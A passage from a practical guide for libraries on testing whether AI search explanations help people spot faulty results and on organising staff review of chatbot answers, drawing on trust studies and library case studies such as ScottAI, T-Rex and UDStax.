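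Higher trust is an improvement only if people trust the right results. Suppose an explanation raises average trust in lists of results from 4 to 5 on a seven-point scale. If people trust only the sound lists more, they have become better at telling them from faulty ones. If they trust both kinds more, they are more likely to act on a faulty list. The average over all lists can rise in either case, so it can't be used to tell which one occurred.

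### A test with planted faults

A librarian can measure fault-finding directly, using a test copy of the system that readers never see:

1. Collect lists of results that two colleagues have separately checked and found sound.
2. Plant one known fault in some of them, such as a retracted article, a record on the wrong topic or a missing paper that no competent search would omit.
3. Let the software produce its usual explanation for every list. Plant the fault before the software ranks anything, because an explanation of the original ranking won't describe a list that someone has edited afterwards.
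4. Randomly assign people to see the lists with or without explanations. Tell everyone that some lists may be faulty, but not how many or in what way.
5. Ask them to flag faulty lists and name the fault. Count a detection only if they name the planted one.
6. Compare detections, false alarms and time taken.

In an invented test with 10 faulty and 30 sound lists, the average person gets these results:

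| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty lists flagged | 5 of 10 (50%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Sound lists flagged | 3 of 30 (10%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
| Flags that are correct | 5 of 8 (62.5%) | 7 of 16 (43.8%) |
| Lists judged correctly | 32 of 40 (80%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |

A supplier could truthfully advertise that its explanations raised detection from 50 to 70 percent. But overall accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent, because people also flagged six more sound lists. They may simply have become more suspicious. Psychologists separate suspicion from skill with a measure called d-prime:

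d-prime = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.7) is 0.52, z(0.3) is −0.52 and z(0.1) is −1.28. Someone who flags lists at random has a d-prime of 0. In the invented test, d-prime is 1.28 without explanations and 1.05 with them, so the explanations did not make people better at telling faulty lists from sound ones. The librarian might have got much the same result by asking people to flag anything doubtful.

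The explanations could still be worth having if a missed fault does much more harm than a false alarm. In the test, people given explanations found two more faults but raised six more false alarms, or three for each extra fault. This ratio rises when faults are rarer. If 50 of 1,000 lists are faulty and the rates stay the same, explanations raise the faults found from 25 to 35 and the false alarms from 95 to 285. At five minutes per false alarm, staff would spend almost 16 extra hours to find ten more faults. People who seldom meet a fault may also look less carefully than they did in the test.

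Ten faulty lists are too few for a firm conclusion, however many people judge them, because the explanation might help more or less with a different ten. The librarian needs several examples of each kind of fault and should report the results for each kind separately, because seeing the matched words may help people notice a record on the wrong topic but can't show them that a paper is missing.

A third group should see explanations with no useful information, such as randomly highlighted words. If this group finds as many faults as the group with real explanations, people probably benefited from looking longer rather than from the information in the real explanations.

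After the test, the librarian should show participants which lists were faulty. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a consistently right chatbot 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong one 21 percent. Without that feedback, they followed the right one 38 percent of the time and the wrong one 48 percent, and showed no sign of learning which to distrust. The experiments did not involve search, but library users also seldom find out whether an answer was right.

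### What researchers have tested in search

None of the search studies described here counted both detections and false alarms. The last column gives the nearest evidence.

| Explanation | People and task | What changed | Did it help people find faults? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement that an answer lacks sources or omits a topic | Crowd workers choosing between two answers | More people trusted the better answer | They heeded a warning, but did not have to find the weakness themselves |
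| Article details, filters and a choice of rankers | Students, researchers and others auditing Wikipedia search | They recognised patterns of bias | Unknown, because the task with a planted fault did not include these features |
| Summary of the top five results | Social scientists and students looking for sources | Half preferred it; no reliable effect on the main ratings | Not measured |
| Citations | Adults rating AI-written answers | Trust rose, even when citations were wrong | Two experiments conflict |
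| Colours that mark the AI's confidence | US adults rating AI-written answers | Trust fell | Not measured |
| General description of how AI search works | US adults rating AI-written answers | No average effect, but people new to AI trusted the answers more | Not measured |

### The manipulated ranking in Glasgow

The most realistic of these tests took place at the University of Glasgow in November and December 2025. For *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops with a total of 21 people, mostly students and researchers, plus a software engineer, a service designer and a retired educator. Each workshop lasted two and a half hours and started with a practice audit of TikTok against Article 27 of the Digital Services Act. Participants then used a search tool the researchers had built on a copy of the English Wikipedia.

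In the first task, participants searched for "famous doctor" with BM25, which matched the two words literally and returned few biographies of doctors. They found the results poor but attributed this to the limits of keyword matching.

In the second task, a neural reranker reordered BM25's top 100 results for the same query. It scored a perfect 1 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality that gives most credit for relevant documents near the top, while BM25 scored 0.09. One of the researchers had judged which articles were relevant. Participants found the new list much more credible. They also noticed that most of the doctors were men and that many were European, which the relevance score did not reflect, but this did not make them doubt how the ranker worked.

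The third task added the transparency controls. Participants could switch between the two rankers, see details such as an article's country, page views and available languages, and filter the results by these details. They could also turn on an automatic function that evened out how often different groups appeared.

These features helped people recognise patterns of bias, but also led them to ask what the collection contained and why the ranker placed certain articles higher. The interface gave them no way to act on the answers. One participant compared filtering to "adding tape to fix a problem that occurred much earlier". The comparison is fair, because a filter on the reranked results can't bring in a biography that BM25 left out of its top 100.

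For the fourth task, the researchers manipulated the neural ranking so that an irrelevant biography appeared among the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. They chose a query with a narrow meaning and showed only five results to make the fault easier to spot. Participants still accepted the list as genuine. They became suspicious only after the facilitators asked them several times to look closely at individual results. One group then asked why the biography ranked where it did.

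These participants had volunteered for an audit, had just practised one and had only five titles to read. Their failure is strong evidence that telling people to audit a system doesn't ensure that they examine each result. Rezk and colleagues attribute it to the trust that participants had developed in the neural ranker during the second task. That is plausible, but every group did the tasks in the same order and nobody saw a manipulated list from BM25, so tiredness or ordinary skimming could have had the same effect.

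The workshops also can't show whether transparency would have exposed the fault, because the fourth task used the plain interface without the controls. The researchers didn't ask people to re-examine a comparable list with no fault, and participants might have become suspicious of that too after several requests to look again. In a planted-fault test, the facilitator should therefore use the same neutral wording for every list and count only what people find before any further hint.

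### When the explanation states the weakness

Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, got a much more encouraging result when they tested whether explanations lead people to trust the better of two AI-written answers. For each of 30 questions, they prepared one answer from relevant passages and a weaker one that either came from the language model's memory, without any sources, or covered only one aspect of the topic.

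The 21 participants, recruited through a crowdsourcing site, rated on a five-point scale which of two answers they trusted more, then rated the same pair again with explanations. They trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 judgements (28 percent) without explanations and in 165 (55 percent) with them. In 69 judgements, participants switched from the weaker answer to the better one. The net gain was 81, so at least 12 more judgements moved to the better answer from no preference.

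The explanations largely told participants which answers were weak. A good answer came with its supporting passages or a statement that it covered several aspects of the topic. A weak one came with a warning that it had "no traceable origin", that nobody could reliably check its claims against sources, or that it might miss important points on a named subject. The experiment therefore tests whether people heed a warning more than whether they can find a fault. A search system could give such a warning only if it could detect the weakness itself. Software can easily record that it generated an answer without retrieving anything, but it can't so easily detect that an answer misrepresents a source.

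Even with the warning on the screen, participants did not favour the better answer, meaning the better documented or more complete one, in 135 of 300 judgements. Some preferred the weaker answer because it was clearer or gave more practical advice. Others thought that sources didn't matter for a question of taste, such as which Marvel film is best. These participants were not necessarily wrong, since an answer from a model's memory can be accurate.

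The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain because participants were asked the same question twice, with new information in between, which can encourage people to change their minds. A comparison group with uninformative explanations would have shown how many people change their minds anyway. Participants also correctly answered only 425 of 600 control questions about what the answers covered, although Łajewska and Balog consider this a sign of high data quality.

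It is also unclear which kind of explanation worked best. Of the 69 switches, links from each statement to a source caused 27, a list of supporting passages caused 23, and notes on coverage caused 19. Yet the paper's introduction describes the list of passages, which it calls source attribution, as having the strongest effect on trust. The differences in switches are too small to rank the three kinds. Each kind was also tested on a different set of ten questions, and the coverage questions were more often matters of opinion.

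### Summaries of search results

*AI Overviews in Academic Search* (Schott, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested a summary placed above an ordinary list of search results at GESIS, a German social science research institute. A language model writes one short paragraph about the top five records, with a numbered link to each. The summary is meant to help people decide which records to open, not to answer their question.

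The researchers first had two models write summaries for ten queries and compared each summary with the titles, abstracts and keywords it was based on. They judged five of GPT-4o mini's ten summaries fully correct, four partly correct and one incorrect. For Llama 4 Scout, an open model, they judged two correct and eight partly correct. Some summaries had more than one kind of error.

| Error | GPT-4o mini | Llama 4 Scout |
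|---|---|---|
| Description inaccurate or not supported by the record | 3 | 3 |
| Guess about how a study relates to the query | 3 | 0 |
| One of the five results left out | 2 | 0 |
| Wrong or invented study number | 0 | 4 |
| Fault in formatting or language | 0 | 2 |
| Unrelated studies grouped together | 0 | 2 |

Some of these errors are much easier to notice than others. A reader can find an omitted result by comparing the summary with the list below it, and may discover a wrong study number by following the link. To catch an unsupported description, she has to read the abstract, which the summary is supposed to save her from doing.

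Ten social scientists and 20 social science students then each did two ten-minute searches, one with summaries by GPT-4o mini and one without. The four main ratings all slightly favoured the summaries, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Average workload was 23.7 out of 100 with summaries and 28.9 without. On seven-point scales, usefulness was 5.39 with summaries and 5.11 without, satisfaction was 5.37 and 4.90, and confidence in choosing what to explore was 5.43 and 5.13.

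People also reported less mental effort with the summaries. This difference would be significant if it were the only one tested, but Schott and colleagues tested six workload scales separately without correcting for the number of tests. Six independent tests at the usual 5 percent level have about a 26 percent chance of producing at least one false positive. The researchers present the finding as exploratory, and it is a reason to run a larger study.

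Half of the participants preferred the version with summaries, eight preferred the one without, and seven had no preference. Those who liked the summaries mostly valued the speed or having a quick overview to start from, and some participants thought they would be more useful for unfamiliar topics. The screen showed only the first four lines of each summary by default, and people expanded a summary about once per search on average. One participant never noticed the feature.

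The study can't show whether participants noticed errors, because the researchers did not ask them to look for mistakes or record which of the summaries shown to them were wrong. In the earlier check, half of GPT-4o mini's summaries were not rated "correct". A rise in confidence would be welcome if the summary was correct but harmful if it was wrong. A library could test whether people find faults by planting errors from the error table, so that some summaries omit a result, some give a wrong study number and some add an unsupported detail.

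### Citations that raise trust even when they are wrong

Readers can use citations to check an answer, but earlier audits have shown that the citations often don't support it. For *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025), Li and Aral showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI-written answers to questions about public issues such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. People trusted an answer more when it came with references, and the increase was the same even if the references were invented, broken or otherwise invalid.

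References had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on those who had never worked in a technology industry. The effect also depended on the topic and was significant for three of the nine questions, which were about inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police and jobs that AI might replace.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, reached a partly different conclusion. They had 303 people recruited online each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. Each answer came with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either web pages found by searching for the answer's text or pages taken at random from other people's questions. Citations raised trust, and five raised it no more than one did, but people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with relevant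 ones.

The two experiments used different kinds of wrong citation, which may explain the conflict. A page from somebody else's question is likely to be about another topic, and its web address may reveal this, whereas an invented reference can look exactly right. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment also chose their own questions and may have known more about the subjects. A library that tests citations should therefore plant both obvious and subtle errors. If people catch only the obvious ones, the citations offer little protection against the subtle ones, which matter most.

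Li and Aral tested two other kinds of explanation. One was coloured highlighting in the answer, orange where the AI was supposedly uncertain and green where it was confident. Highlighting lowered trust, more so when all of it was orange. They claim in the abstract that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but no group saw only green, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of high confidence. They also made the highlighting independent of the information in the answer, so the result doesn't show how people would respond to colours that reliably mark the weak sentences.

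Other participants read Google's own description of how its AI search works, including its claim that high-quality web results reduce errors. On average, the description made no difference to trust, but people who had never used generative AI trusted the answers more after reading it. Because the description was the same for every answer, it raised their trust without helping them tell good answers from bad ones.

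### How often people check the sources

People rarely look at citations when little depends on the answer. Ding and colleagues recorded whether participants hovered over a citation, which displayed its web address. Participants did so for 193 of 1,976 answers with citations, or 9.8 percent, though 42 percent of them did it at least once. Glancing at an address takes much less effort than reading the page, so the share of answers that people checked properly was probably even lower.

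People gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. Checking may have reduced their trust, or they may have checked because they already had doubts. People who checked a random citation rated the answer 7.55 on average, close to the 7.73 for answers without citations. A quick check may be enough to remove the unearned trust, but only a minority of people checked.

Evidence on whether AI answers reduce visits to sources is mixed. Schott and colleagues cite several studies in which people using chatbots or AI answer engines visited fewer original sources. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which Google's AI Overviews attracted attention but did not change how often people clicked on results. In their own study, people opened 3.8 results per search with summaries and 4.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The type of tool may explain the disagreement,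 because a chatbot can replace the list of results, while a summary above the list leaves the sources one click away.

Some researchers admit to skipping checks too. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 13 of 75 authors said they cite papers suggested by AI without reading them, and 39 of 94 said they copy reference data without checking it. People may underreport bad habits, so the true figures may be higher.

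Researchers working on a topic they know appear to be more careful. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, use Elicit and Research Rabbit, which finds papers through citation links. The participants thought aloud during sessions of 60 to 90 minutes.

| What the researchers saw or heard | Participants, of 15 |
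|---|---|
| Judged papers by familiar authors, journal, citation count or similar signs | 15 |
| Kept AI to low-stakes tasks, such as a first overview | 10 |
| Complained that they couldn't see where results came from or how the tool chose them | 9 |
| Checked names, dates, citations or abstracts by hand, often repeatedly | 8 |
| Objected that the tools sound confident whatever the evidence | 7 |

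A familiar author is a reasonable sign that a paper is worth reading, but it doesn't show whether an AI tool has summarised the paper correctly. Relying on familiar authors also works only for people who already know the field. First-year students, who most need an explanation, have the least knowledge to test it with. One participant, an associate professor, worried that students would not be able to judge whether the information applied.

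The contrast with the 9.8 percent may come from expertise, higher stakes or being watched. People may check more when they have to think aloud in front of a researcher than when they are alone. Gautam and colleagues planted no faults, so nobody knows how many errors the checking caught or how many sound papers the participants wrongly dismissed.

The participants' complaints suggest which explanations are worth testing. They wanted to know which databases a tool had searched and why it had chosen a paper. Four of the drug-development researchers interviewed for *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) found it hard to judge whether a summary was accurate when its claims had no links to the source passages.

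A library could test such links by planting unsupported statements in some answers, then giving half of the participants a link to the whole article and the other half a link to the exact passage. The passage link should save time but could also hide faults. In the earlier invented answer, "Budget cuts caused the closures" cites an article that lists budget cuts as one of four causes. A reader who sees only the highlighted sentence about budgets may accept the statement, while one who looks through the article may notice the other three causes.

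## Organising human review so that it catches errors

Most users don't check an AI answer against its sources. In an experiment described in Science News' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, only about a quarter of some 800 people opened any of the links they were offered. A library that runs an assistant therefore needs staff to check its answers. Staff seldom have time to read every answer, and they miss some of the errors in the answers they do read.

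### Choosing which answers to read

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an assistant gives 10,000 answers in a month and 500 are wrong. A reviewer takes three minutes to compare an answer with its source and catches 80 percent of the wrong answers she checks. A rule flags 1,000 answers as risky, including half of the wrong ones. Users complain about 75 answers, of which 25 are wrong.

| What staff read | Answers read | Wrong answers among them | Errors caught | Hours |
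|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| A random 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| The flagged 10% | 1,000 | 250 | 200 | 50 |
| Complaints | 75 | 25 | 20 | 4 |

For the same 50 hours, reading flagged answers catches five times as many errors as reading a random sample. Reviewing complaints catches the most errors per hour, but only those that users notice and bother to report. At the Stevens Institute of Technology, researchers had people study with a chatbot that made mistakes. The learners could check its answers with an online textbook and search engines, and every response had a report button that they got a small bonus for using. They still had only about a 15 percent chance of reporting an error. Library users get no bonus, so a low number of complaints in a month is poor evidence that there were few errors.

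Staff can use the log to flag answers that cite no source or an old one, conversations in which the user objected or repeated a question, and topics where a mistake could make the reader lose money or miss a deadline. They should read every answer on especially serious topics, such as fines or exam access. A second language model can also choose answers for people to read. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* considers this use for medical answers, but warns that the two models may make the same errors. The second model would then fail to select the answers containing those errors for review.

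### Why a random sample is still needed

In the invented month, one in four flagged answers is wrong, compared with one in 20 overall. Reviewers who read only flagged answers therefore can't estimate the overall error rate or find the 250 errors the rule missed.

The library could spend the same 50 hours on 700 of the flagged answers and 300 chosen at random from the 9,000 unflagged ones. The reviewer would typically find 140 errors in the first group and seven in the second. Dividing each count by 0.8 allows for the errors she misses.

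| Group | Errors found | Estimated errors among answers read | Estimated errors in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: 700 read of 1,000 | 140 | 175 | 250 |
| Unflagged: 300 read of 9,000 | 7 | 8.75 | 262 |

The estimated total is 512 errors, or 5.1 percent of all answers, and the rule flagged about half of them. Seven errors are too few for a precise estimate. The 95 percent range for the unflagged group is roughly 110 to 530 errors, so the rule might be catching anywhere from a third to 70 percent of all errors. Combining several months of data would narrow the range.

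This plan catches 147 errors instead of 200, but it lets the library check whether its flagging works. Suppose the supplier changes the model and reviewers then find half as many errors among flagged answers. The assistant may have improved, or it may now make mistakes that the rule doesn't flag. The library can find out which only by reviewing the random sample.

False alarms matter more in the random sample. If the reviewer marked one in 100 of the correct unflagged answers as wrong, she would add about three false errors to the seven real ones. A second person should therefore confirm each error before the library counts it.

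Staff can sample only the conversations that the library keeps. Duke Medical Center Library's *Meet our AI Library Chatbot* promises that "no data will be collected from you" and invites feedback by email. If that promise covers the text of conversations, staff have no log to sample and must rely on emailed feedback and their own test questions.

### What makes reviewers miss errors

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls errors of commission and errors of omission. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she approves a wrong answer because the assistant gave it. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the software raised no warning, such as by skimming an unflagged answer. If flagged and randomly selected answers are mixed in one unlabelled queue, reviewers can't tell which ones were flagged.

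Errors are harder to catch when they are rare. A reviewer who approved all 10,000 answers without reading them would be right 95 percent of the time, and each correct answer gives a careful reviewer another reason to relax. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which presents two studies of oversight methods, stresses how hard it is to help people judge output from a system they know is usually correct.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how far trained people will follow a system they have come to trust. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

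| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns includes both the help from right suggestions and the harm from wrong ones, so it overstates the harm. Even so, the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

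Time pressure and fatigue probably make people check less. A trial registration on MedPath lists both as aggravating factors for doctors, though as background to the trial rather than a finding. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more as its output becomes harder to verify. A library can help its reviewers by showing the cited passage and the page's date beside each answer.

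Fluent writing may have the same effect. Some of the trainee doctors interviewed for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* named persuasive, plausible-sounding answers as a possible source of bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls the concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

Reviewers' lack of authority is a further problem, although none of these experiments tested it. Finding faults achieves little if the reviewer can't withdraw an answer, change a web page or get a reply from the supplier. The library should decide in advance which of these she can do without asking anyone.

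### Evidence that review can give false assurance

Ben Green made the best-known case against relying on reviewers in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the checking the policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable without fixing them. He wanted agencies to produce evidence that a form of oversight works before relying on it.

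*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. When people alone were more accurate than the AI, the combination tended to do better than either. Librarians checking answers about their own library may well be more accurate than the AI, since they know the library's services and can look things up. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about current language models.

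*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in which some physicians were given language model advice containing errors and others were given error-free advice. All had training in AI and could choose whether to consult the model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent in the group with error-free advice and 14 percentage points lower in the group whose advice contained errors. Both groups had AI advice, so the difference measures the effect of the errors, not of "AI exposure" as the newsletter says.

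Reviewing a draft is closer to what library staff do. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which doctors checked AI-drafted replies to patients. On average, they missed two-thirds of the drafts that contained errors. If library staff did no better, they would catch about 167 errors by reading all 10,000 answers in the invented month. A careful reviewer who read only the 1,000 flagged answers would catch 200.

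*For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. A garbled word may be easier to spot than a fluent false statement, though, and the paper warns that omissions are particularly hard to identify. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

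These results vary too much for a library to assume any particular catch rate. Until a library has measured how many errors its own staff catch, it has no basis for citing staff review as an assurance of accuracy.

### Measuring and raising the catch rate

A supervisor can measure the catch rate by seeding the review queue with answers that contain known errors. This works like the planted-fault test described earlier, but during ordinary work. Errors that real users have encountered make the best seeds, because invented ones tend to be too obvious. No seed should reach a user. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 seeds, the catch rate is 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 66 to 90 percent.

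The supervisor removes the seeds before estimating the assistant's error rate. As in the planted-fault test, she also counts the sound answers that reviewers mark as faulty. Seeds may make reviewers more alert than usual, so the measured catch rate may be slightly too high. For the same reason, a few seeds are worth keeping in the queue permanently.

A reviewer can reduce automation bias by finding her own answer before she sees the assistant's, a precaution already suggested for screening. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which over-reliance fell when people were asked to decide before seeing an AI recommendation. For example, if a user has asked whether the library lends laptops, the reviewer opens the current equipment page, writes "yes, for three days" and only then reads the assistant's answer. This takes longer, so a library might reserve it for high-stakes topics and part of the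 random sample.

A second reader catches some of what the first one missed. If two people each catch 80 percent of the 250 errors among the flagged answers and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96 percent, or 240. But as in screening, both will miss some of the same errors. If 20 of the errors are so convincing that neither reader could notice them, the total falls to about 226, which is still 26 more than one reader would find. Using the same 50 hours to check another 1,000 unflagged answers would catch about 22, so the second reading is a slightly better use of the time here.

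The second reader should not see the first reader's verdicts. *Popular GenAI Chatbots Vary in Capabilities to Answer Academic Reference Questions* had two researchers independently rate all 112 chatbot answers in its test.

Two independent readings can also be used to estimate the catch rate without seeds, much as the overlap between two searches was used to estimate how complete a benchmark was. If each reader finds 200 errors and 160 of them are found by both, each has caught 80 percent of the errors the other found, so the estimated catch rate is 80 percent. This estimate is too high if there are errors that both readers tend to miss, which convincing seeds can reveal.

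A library that uses these measures together largely answers Green's objection, because they produce the evidence he asked for. If that evidence shows that reviewers catch too few errors, the library has to change their working conditions, restrict the assistant to topics it handles well, or switch it off.

### ScottAI at Carnegie Mellon

Carnegie Mellon University Libraries launched ScottAI, an assistant that answers questions about the library, in July 2025. CMU Libraries' *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) describes a mistake ScottAI made in February 2026. A user asked whether the library offered an audiobook streaming service, and ScottAI wrongly answered yes because it treated a library news article from 2019 as current. When the user questioned the answer, ScottAI repeated it.

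Simple flags for the article's age and the user's objection would have caught this error. A reviewer who looked up the service before reading the answer would also have been less likely to start from a seven-year-old news item. Checking whether the source supported the answer might not have caught the error, because the source was the library's own website.

The first version of ScottAI drew mainly on web pages and frequently asked questions. Lan has since connected it to live library systems, including the catalogue, the list of databases and the university archives. The agent has to choose the right source for each question, so librarians write descriptions of what each source contains and when to search it. They also write instructions on when the agent should ask the user a question instead of guessing.

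One conversation shows why such instructions matter. A user wanted research by Charles M. Eastman on building information modelling, but ScottAI's first search returned information about Charles M. Blow, a newspaper columnist. The agent asked for clarification and eventually directed the user to CumInCAD, an index of research on computer-aided architectural design.

Lan also asks librarians to try to make the assistant fail, using questions from their own subjects and reference work. When someone finds a weak answer, he examines the conversation to find the cause. Some of these tests have exposed outdated or incomplete web pages, and correcting those pages helps people who never use ScottAI. Librarians choose difficult questions on purpose, so the failure rate in these tests would be a poor estimate of the rate for ordinary users.

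To find that out, Carnegie Mellon could read every session. Users logged 1,414 in the first year, or about 27 a week. At three minutes each, one person could read a week's sessions in under an hour and a half, though long conversations would take more time. Reading only a 10 percent sample would save little work and miss most of the errors. If 5 percent of sessions contained an error, the sample would include only about seven of the year's 71 or so.

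Lan regards the agent as a first point of contact for routine questions. In a demonstration, it refers a user who asks about managing research data to the library's specialists instead of attempting the consultation itself. A library can test these referrals by writing 20 questions that staff should handle and 20 that don't need staff, then counting missed and unnecessary referrals. Both counts are needed because an assistant that referred every question to staff would have no missed referrals.

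### Review at other libraries

The University of Calgary has one of the longest records of routine review. OCLC Research's *Implementing an AI reference chatbot at the University of Calgary Library* describes T-Rex, an assistant that went live in August 2021 and began generating its own text in February 2023. Each week, staff use anonymous reports to rate its answers from 1 to 5. Half of all questions receive an answer rated 4 or 5.

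The other half aren't necessarily wrong. An answer that fails because the topic isn't on the library's website may get a 2, while one that only tells the user to type the topic into the search box can get a 3 or 4. The scale mixes correctness with usefulness, so a library that wants an error rate should record the two separately. OCLC Research adds that T-Rex "deflects half of all questions from live reference chat". The ratings alone can't establish this, because a user who received a good answer may still have asked a person.

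Calgary also published how much staff time the work takes. In the first year, the team spent about five hours a week writing 10 to 15 custom answers, mostly to questions that came up more than three times in a week. Monitoring now takes about one hour. The library has redirected the equivalent of 1.5 full-time posts to other work.

Between 12 and 15 percent of T-Rex's users ask for a person. OCLC Research describes them as people who prefer human contact even when the chatbot could probably answer. Some may have received a poor answer first, so staff should read these conversations before assuming that users simply preferred a person. Users can click through to a librarian only during service hours. At other times, a chatbot should at least let them leave their question and a contact address.

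The University of Delaware's pilot assistant, UDStax, shows the limits of review when staff can't change the model. *It Takes a Village* (Estes, Twomey and Johnson, 2024) describes the pilot, which was built on GPT-3.5, a model now long out of date. Every week, the team exported all questions and answers and divided them among three departments, whose staff marked each answer satisfactory or not and wrote corrections. Technical staff then revised the website, the assistant's instructions or the material supplied to it.

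After six weeks in public use, the answers were not markedly better or worse than during training, despite continued repairs. The biggest fault was invented or incorrect web links, which GPT-3.5 was known to produce. Reviewers kept finding such links, but their repairs only partly reduced the problem, and the team began to discuss testing a newer model.

Some published figures do not measure accuracy. UF Libraries (2026) reports that the University of Florida's chatbot has answered 65 percent of inquiries since 2024, but this figure counts every answer, whether or not it was right.

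### What to do when staff find an error

1. Save the conversation, the sources and the date, and block the answer if it could do harm.
2. Find the cause and correct it at the source.
3. Search the log for other users who received the same wrong answer.
4. Tell those users, where the library can reach them.
5. Add the question to a set of regression tests, which staff rerun after every change to check that old faults have not returned.
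6. Report the error to the supplier if the library can't fix the cause itself.

The cause determines the repair.

| Cause | How staff recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Outdated page | The answer matches the page, but the page is old | Update, date or withdraw the page |
| Missing page | No library page answers the question | Write one, or refer the question to staff |
| Wrong page chosen | A current page exists, but the assistant used another | Change the sources or instructions |
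| Page misread | The assistant used the right page but stated something else | Simplify the page, and report the fault to the supplier |

One of Calgary's errors occurred because a page was missing from the website. T-Rex wrongly told a user that they could not return a book already declared lost. Staff counted at least 15 different circumstances that could apply to a lost item, too many to explain neatly on the website. They instead created a rule so that any question containing words such as "lost" and "book" would get the address of a staff member or service to contact. The rule will sometimes misfire, and someone who has lost a library card and wants to borrow a book could get the same message, but an unnecessary referral does less harm than a wrong refusal.

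For simpler faults, Calgary's staff advise correcting the website instead of writing a special answer into the chatbot. Correcting only the chatbot leaves the web page wrong and gives staff two texts to maintain.

The library often cannot tell the user about an error because it has deliberately not recorded who asked. Delaware's software had no way to collect contact details even from people who wanted a follow-up. An optional email field would let users choose to be contacted, and the library could delete the addresses after a short period. For a serious error, the library can also post a correction where the assistant appears.

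A regression test should list the facts that a correct answer must contain, because the assistant's wording will vary. For the audiobook question, the test could require "no" and reject any answer based on the 2019 article. A follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would check whether the assistant repeats a mistake when challenged. Staff should run each test several times. They should also date the expected answer, because "no" will become wrong if the library subscribes to an audiobook service.

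*Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (2025), a developer's account of a chatbot for a government department, describes a starting test set of 60 questions with model answers, written by expert economists. A library could start with 60 common enquiries and add every question that produces a confirmed error. Passing all the tests doesn't give an error rate for new questions, so reviewers still have to check a random sample of answers.

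A report to the supplier should include the exact question, the system's answer, the correct answer with its source, the product version and the number of repeat runs that produced the fault. Staff should ask when the fault will be repaired and rerun the test when the supplier announces the repair.

Referring questions to a person needs the same attention as correction. At the University of South Florida, staff set the rules for referral in the configuration of their assistant, LINK (USF Libraries, *LINK*, 2025). After testing with staff, faculty and students and a survey of users, Fruehauf, Schmidt and Boczar still named stronger routes to human help as a priority (*User Perspectives on LINK*, 2026).

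### What training achieves

Training can make people feel more capable without improving their judgement much. At the workshop covered in the CHIIR report by Liu and colleagues, Susan Archambault, who heads reference and instruction at Loyola Marymount University, said that students' perceived understanding of AI tools rose significantly after instruction, while their actual knowledge improved minimally. The report gives no figures, and the finding concerns students rather than staff. It is still a reason not to judge a course by how confident participants feel at the end, because confident people may check less.

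Knowledge about AI doesn't reliably change behaviour either. Tech & Learning's *The Right AI Can Help Students With Assigned Readings, Suggests New Research* quotes a researcher named Fu on students taking an eight-week course about AI: "They knew better but didn't do better." The physicians in the diagnosis trial had also received AI training, but errors in the advice still lowered their accuracy.

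Knowledge of the subject seems to protect people more. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than their colleagues, and *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more advanced medical training was markedly protective, though with only about 20 trainee doctors. A library should therefore send answers about copyright to a reviewer who knows copyright, even if a colleague has taken more courses on AI.

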